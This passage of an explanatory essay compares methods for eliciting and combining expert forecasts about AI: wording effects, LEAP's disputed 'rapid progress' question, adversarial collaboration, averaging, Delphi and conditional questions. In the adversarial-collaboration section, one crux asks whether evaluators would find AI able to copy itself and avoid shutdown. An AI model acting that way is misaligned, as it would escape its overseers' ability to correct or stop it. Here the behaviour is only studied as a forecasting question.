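*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites the 750,000-fold difference as proof that wording can greatly bias a forecast. The difference doesn't show which answer is better. People who think in whole percentages can hardly go below 1%, so they may overstate tiny risks. The follow-up's examples may have made estimates too low, since one was the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't separate their effects.

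The institute didn't repeat the comparison with superforecasters or experts, who are more used to probabilities and so were probably less affected by the format. But even a hundredfold effect would turn the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI into about 1 in 26,000. So it would be unwise to read much into the difference between a 0.1% and a 0.01% forecast for an unprecedented AI outcome unless people give similar answers in both formats.

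The choice of format wouldn't change the number of misses here, because 5% and 1 in 15 million are both below the 10% threshold. But if the event happened, the logarithmic score's penalty would be 3.0 for the 5% forecast and 16.5 for the 1 in 15 million forecast.

### Tasks and occupations

The 2023 ESPAI's headline forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* by 2047. Other respondents were asked about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast didn't reach an even chance until 2116, 69 years later. In the 2022 round, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

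An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Connacher Murphy, who works on LEAP, replied to Bouchard that people can reasonably dispute whether the two questions are equivalent. Respondents may think that an occupation involves more than a list of tasks, or may picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation".

Asking about tasks rather than occupations can change whether a forecast counts as a miss. In 2023, the combined forecast reached a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations. If machines became able to do all human work in 2030, the occupation forecast would be a miss under the 10% rule and the task forecast would not, even though both came from the same population of researchers.

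Organisers can put each version of a question to a random half of their sample and publish both results, as ESPAI does, so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on the wording. They can't remove this problem by choosing the wording that gives earlier dates.

### The dispute over LEAP's "rapid progress" question

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Respondents forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's forecast for the rapid scenario was 23%.

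Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win.

titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained the error by working through how an expert's belief would translate into an answer. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 10% will choose it anyway. The expected share of votes is:

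0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10% = 28.4%

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so 28.4% is the expert's best answer. If LEAP scored it by absolute error, the best answer would be 10%, because the expert thinks that result is more likely.

An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only a 16% chance. But for an expert who expected the panel to be cautious, with 60% choosing "rapid" if rapid progress happened and 5% if it didn't, the same answer would imply a 33% chance.

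Few respondents are likely to have done this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert expected 23% of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Even with the correction, nobody can tell which question each respondent was answering.

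Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended asking about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, whereas organisers can count votes and reward accurate forecasts of them. He also argued that the problem had no large effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepts that one flawed question out of 18 doesn't invalidate the report, and suggests asking directly for the chance of rapid progress, then adding a question about votes, which organisers can score.

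Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. People who expected less had no lower option, and the scenario may have made fast progress seem normal. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's abilities by 2030 well below 0.1%, but Murphy reported that some people thought AI had already reached them.

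In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Its results in mathematics have since exceeded at least that part of the scenario, but the part about robots is harder to exceed.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used similar scenarios and again asked what a panel of experts would decide. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 10% chance, compared with 20% in LEAP's February 2026 survey, which used a shorter version of the same questionnaire. The paper suggests that the difference may come from who took part or when they answered.

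### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI risk

Adversarial collaboration means structured work in which people who disagree look together for the questions that divide them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes an eight-week process:

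1. Participants read background material and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.
2. They argued online and in video calls, and summarised the other side's case.
3. They proposed "cruxes", questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and might change their minds about 2100.
4. They estimated how likely each crux was, and what they would believe about 2100 if it happened or didn't.
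5. They gave their final forecasts.

| Group | Median time spent | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 31 hours | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 80 hours | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The discussions did not cause all of this small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

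Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

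An example in the report helps explain why the effect is so small. A sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%. A fairly informative crux might have a 20% chance of happening, and would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.4% if it happened or lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. Even after more than tripling, the estimate would be far below the concerned group's 20%.

The groups disagreed more about what would happen after AI became very capable. Both thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Their forecasts of severe harm over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

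Like the superforecasters in the XPT, the sceptics also started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. But progress in many AI abilities wasn't a strong crux, so the benchmark surprises since 2023 probably wouldn't have brought the groups much closer together.

One unusually informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because participants would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, though some might simply follow their peers.

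The two sides in the XPT had barely changed each other's views on long-run risks either. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if people were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if they were trying to support what they already believed.

Neither project shows whether adversarial collaboration reduces misses. The 2023 participants will know more in 2030, when most of their shorter-term questions have answers.

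### What averaging can and can't fix

The median of XPT participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If accuracy scores followed a bell curve, that gain would lift a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. There was also weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat the trend rule.

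Taking a median or average helps because people's individual errors partly cancel out, but errors that everyone shares remain. If all forecasters share an error *b*, and each also has an independent error of typical size *s*, the typical error of the average of *n* forecasts is √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*).

| Shared error | Individual error | Typical error of one forecast | Typical error of the average of 100 |
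|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15 points | 15.8 points | 5.2 points |
| 30 points | 15 points | 33.5 points | 30.0 points |

Averaging removes two-thirds of the error in the top row but only about a tenth in the bottom row. Hypermind's 2022 forecast for the MATH benchmark was probably closer to the bottom row. The actual score was about 38 points above the central forecast, and adding forecasters who had the same few early scores and didn't know about Minerva would hardly have helped.

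Averaging can also go wrong if a few people make enormous errors. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' errors seem to have "fat tails", meaning extreme errors are relatively common. Simulations in the paper show that the average of such forecasts may not stabilize as more people join.

One extreme forecast affects a median less than a mean. If nine people expect a training run to cost $100 million and one expects $10 billion, the mean is about $1.1 billion but the median is still $100 million. But the extreme forecast is sometimes right, and a median hides it. LEAP's median for the Millennium Prize Problems hid the forecasts of its bolder experts in this way.

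Some forecasting projects move the crowd's average further from 50%, because each person usually has only part of the evidence. This worked well in the geopolitical tournaments that identified the first superforecasters, but it would have backfired on AI benchmarks. Superforecasters gave the MATH result a 9.3% chance, and doubling the log-odds would have lowered that to about 1%.

Organisers could also show a trend extrapolation next to the crowd's forecast and ask people who depart from the trend to explain why. Doing this for the cost of training runs would have shown how sharp a slowdown the XPT forecasters were assuming.

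### Methods that target social pressure

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND in the 1950s to reduce the influence of status and personality on expert groups. Experts give their forecasts anonymously, a moderator circulates a summary of the answers and reasons, and everyone can revise over several rounds. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one without embarrassment. But participants still see what the group thinks, so they may sincerely adopt a shared mistake.

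Gene Rowe and George Wright found in a 1999 review that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and about the same in two. Many such experiments used students and general-knowledge questions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used Delphi in 2020 to set priorities for research on AI forecasting, but that exercise produced no predictions to score.

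Some evidence supports rewarding forecasters for predicting other people's answers, as the XPT did. In 2021 Ezra Karger and three colleagues reported that forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting real outcomes. In the XPT, people who were good at predicting others' forecasts also tended to be more accurate on short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, but it's unclear whether this holds over longer periods. The method has a weakness if people hide their views, because someone who believes 20% but expects everybody else to say 2% earns more by saying 2%.

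The psychologist Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" is meant to avoid this by rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tested it in 2012 on about 2,000 psychologists, offering larger charity donations for truthful answers about research misconduct. With this incentive, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% in the control group. This suggests the method can get scientists to admit something embarrassing, though an unpopular forecast is much less embarrassing than fraud.

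Prelec and two colleagues later proposed a related way to combine answers, the "surprisingly popular" rule. People give their own answer and predict how many others will agree. The rule then selects the answer that is more common than predicted, even if only a minority chose it. Suppose 100 researchers say whether AI will solve a famous mathematics problem within a year:

| Answer | People who chose it | Average prediction |
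|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30 | 15 |
| No | 70 | 85 |

A majority vote gives "no", but the rule selects "yes" because 30 is twice the predicted number. This makes sense if the 30 have seen unpublished results and know that most of their colleagues haven't. If they are just unusually optimistic, the rule will choose the wrong answer.

In 2017 Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and skin lesions. It made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. Those questions already had answers, but in 2018 Michael Lee and colleagues used the rule to predict a season of American football games, and it did reasonably well with people who considered themselves extremely knowledgeable. Nobody seems to have tested it on AI forecasts.

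Existing surveys suggest the rule wouldn't always favour bolder answers about AI. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, far fewer people thought scaling would be enough than their colleagues had guessed, so the surprisingly popular answer was that it wouldn't be.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks what people would forecast if some other event happened first. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions in a 2025 pilot with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked how likely AI progress was to become at least three times as fast before 2029. To meet that threshold, two years of progress had to match the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting both more computing and better algorithms.

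| Chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition reduced the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because superforecasters raised their forecasts. Participants would have learned much less from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many already expected such scores by 2027.

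Conditional forecasts didn't resolve the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about extreme societal events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median superforecaster gave every event less than a 0.5% chance, while the median expert gave each more than 18%. Both groups raised their forecasts when assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The participants' written reasons suggest that experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided on that and doubted that even AGI would cause such disruption.

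With only 18 participants, one or two people could have changed the medians considerably. METR also warns that the experts weren't representative of AI specialists, and that some participants may have understood the definition of acceleration differently.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues put conditional questions to a larger group of 69 economists and 52 AI experts. The median economist expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or 3.5% if AI progress was rapid by 2030. Across all the experts, differences between the rapid scenario and the other two accounted for only about 5% of the variation in these growth forecasts. Most of the rest came from the experts' own uncertainty within each scenario, so learning how fast AI progressed would leave most of the uncertainty about growth.

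Conditional questions could reduce misses by making forecasters commit in advance to what would change their minds. But forecasters have to choose the right sign to watch for. Daniel Litt chose six-month software projects as his sign for mathematics, and it turned out to be the wrong one.

### Which methods have the best evidence?

Medians and trend extrapolation are the only methods that organisers have compared with a substantial number of actual outcomes, few of which concerned AI. ESPAI's wording experiments involved far more AI researchers, but they don't establish whether the changes in wording that altered answers also improved them. The table therefore ranks wording third. Premortems and red teams would go near the bottom, because nobody seems to have tested whether they improve people's AI forecasts.

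| Rank | Method | Evidence on AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taking a group's median | More accurate than individuals across 38 XPT questions, but still far too low on AI benchmarks |
| 2 | Trend extrapolation | As good as the XPT medians overall, better on training costs, poor on MATH in 2022 |
| 3 | Asking in several wordings | Large experiments show big effects on answers, with no test of accuracy |
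| 4 | Conditional questions | A pilot with 18 people narrowed one disagreement, and a larger survey separated AI progress from its economic effects |
| 5 | Adversarial collaboration | 22 people barely changed their minds, and most of their short-term questions remain open until 2030 |
| 6 | Rewards for predicting others' answers | Used in the XPT, with no separate test of whether they improved AI forecasts |
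| 7 | Delphi and the "surprisingly popular" rule | Encouraging results on other subjects, no known test on AI outcomes |
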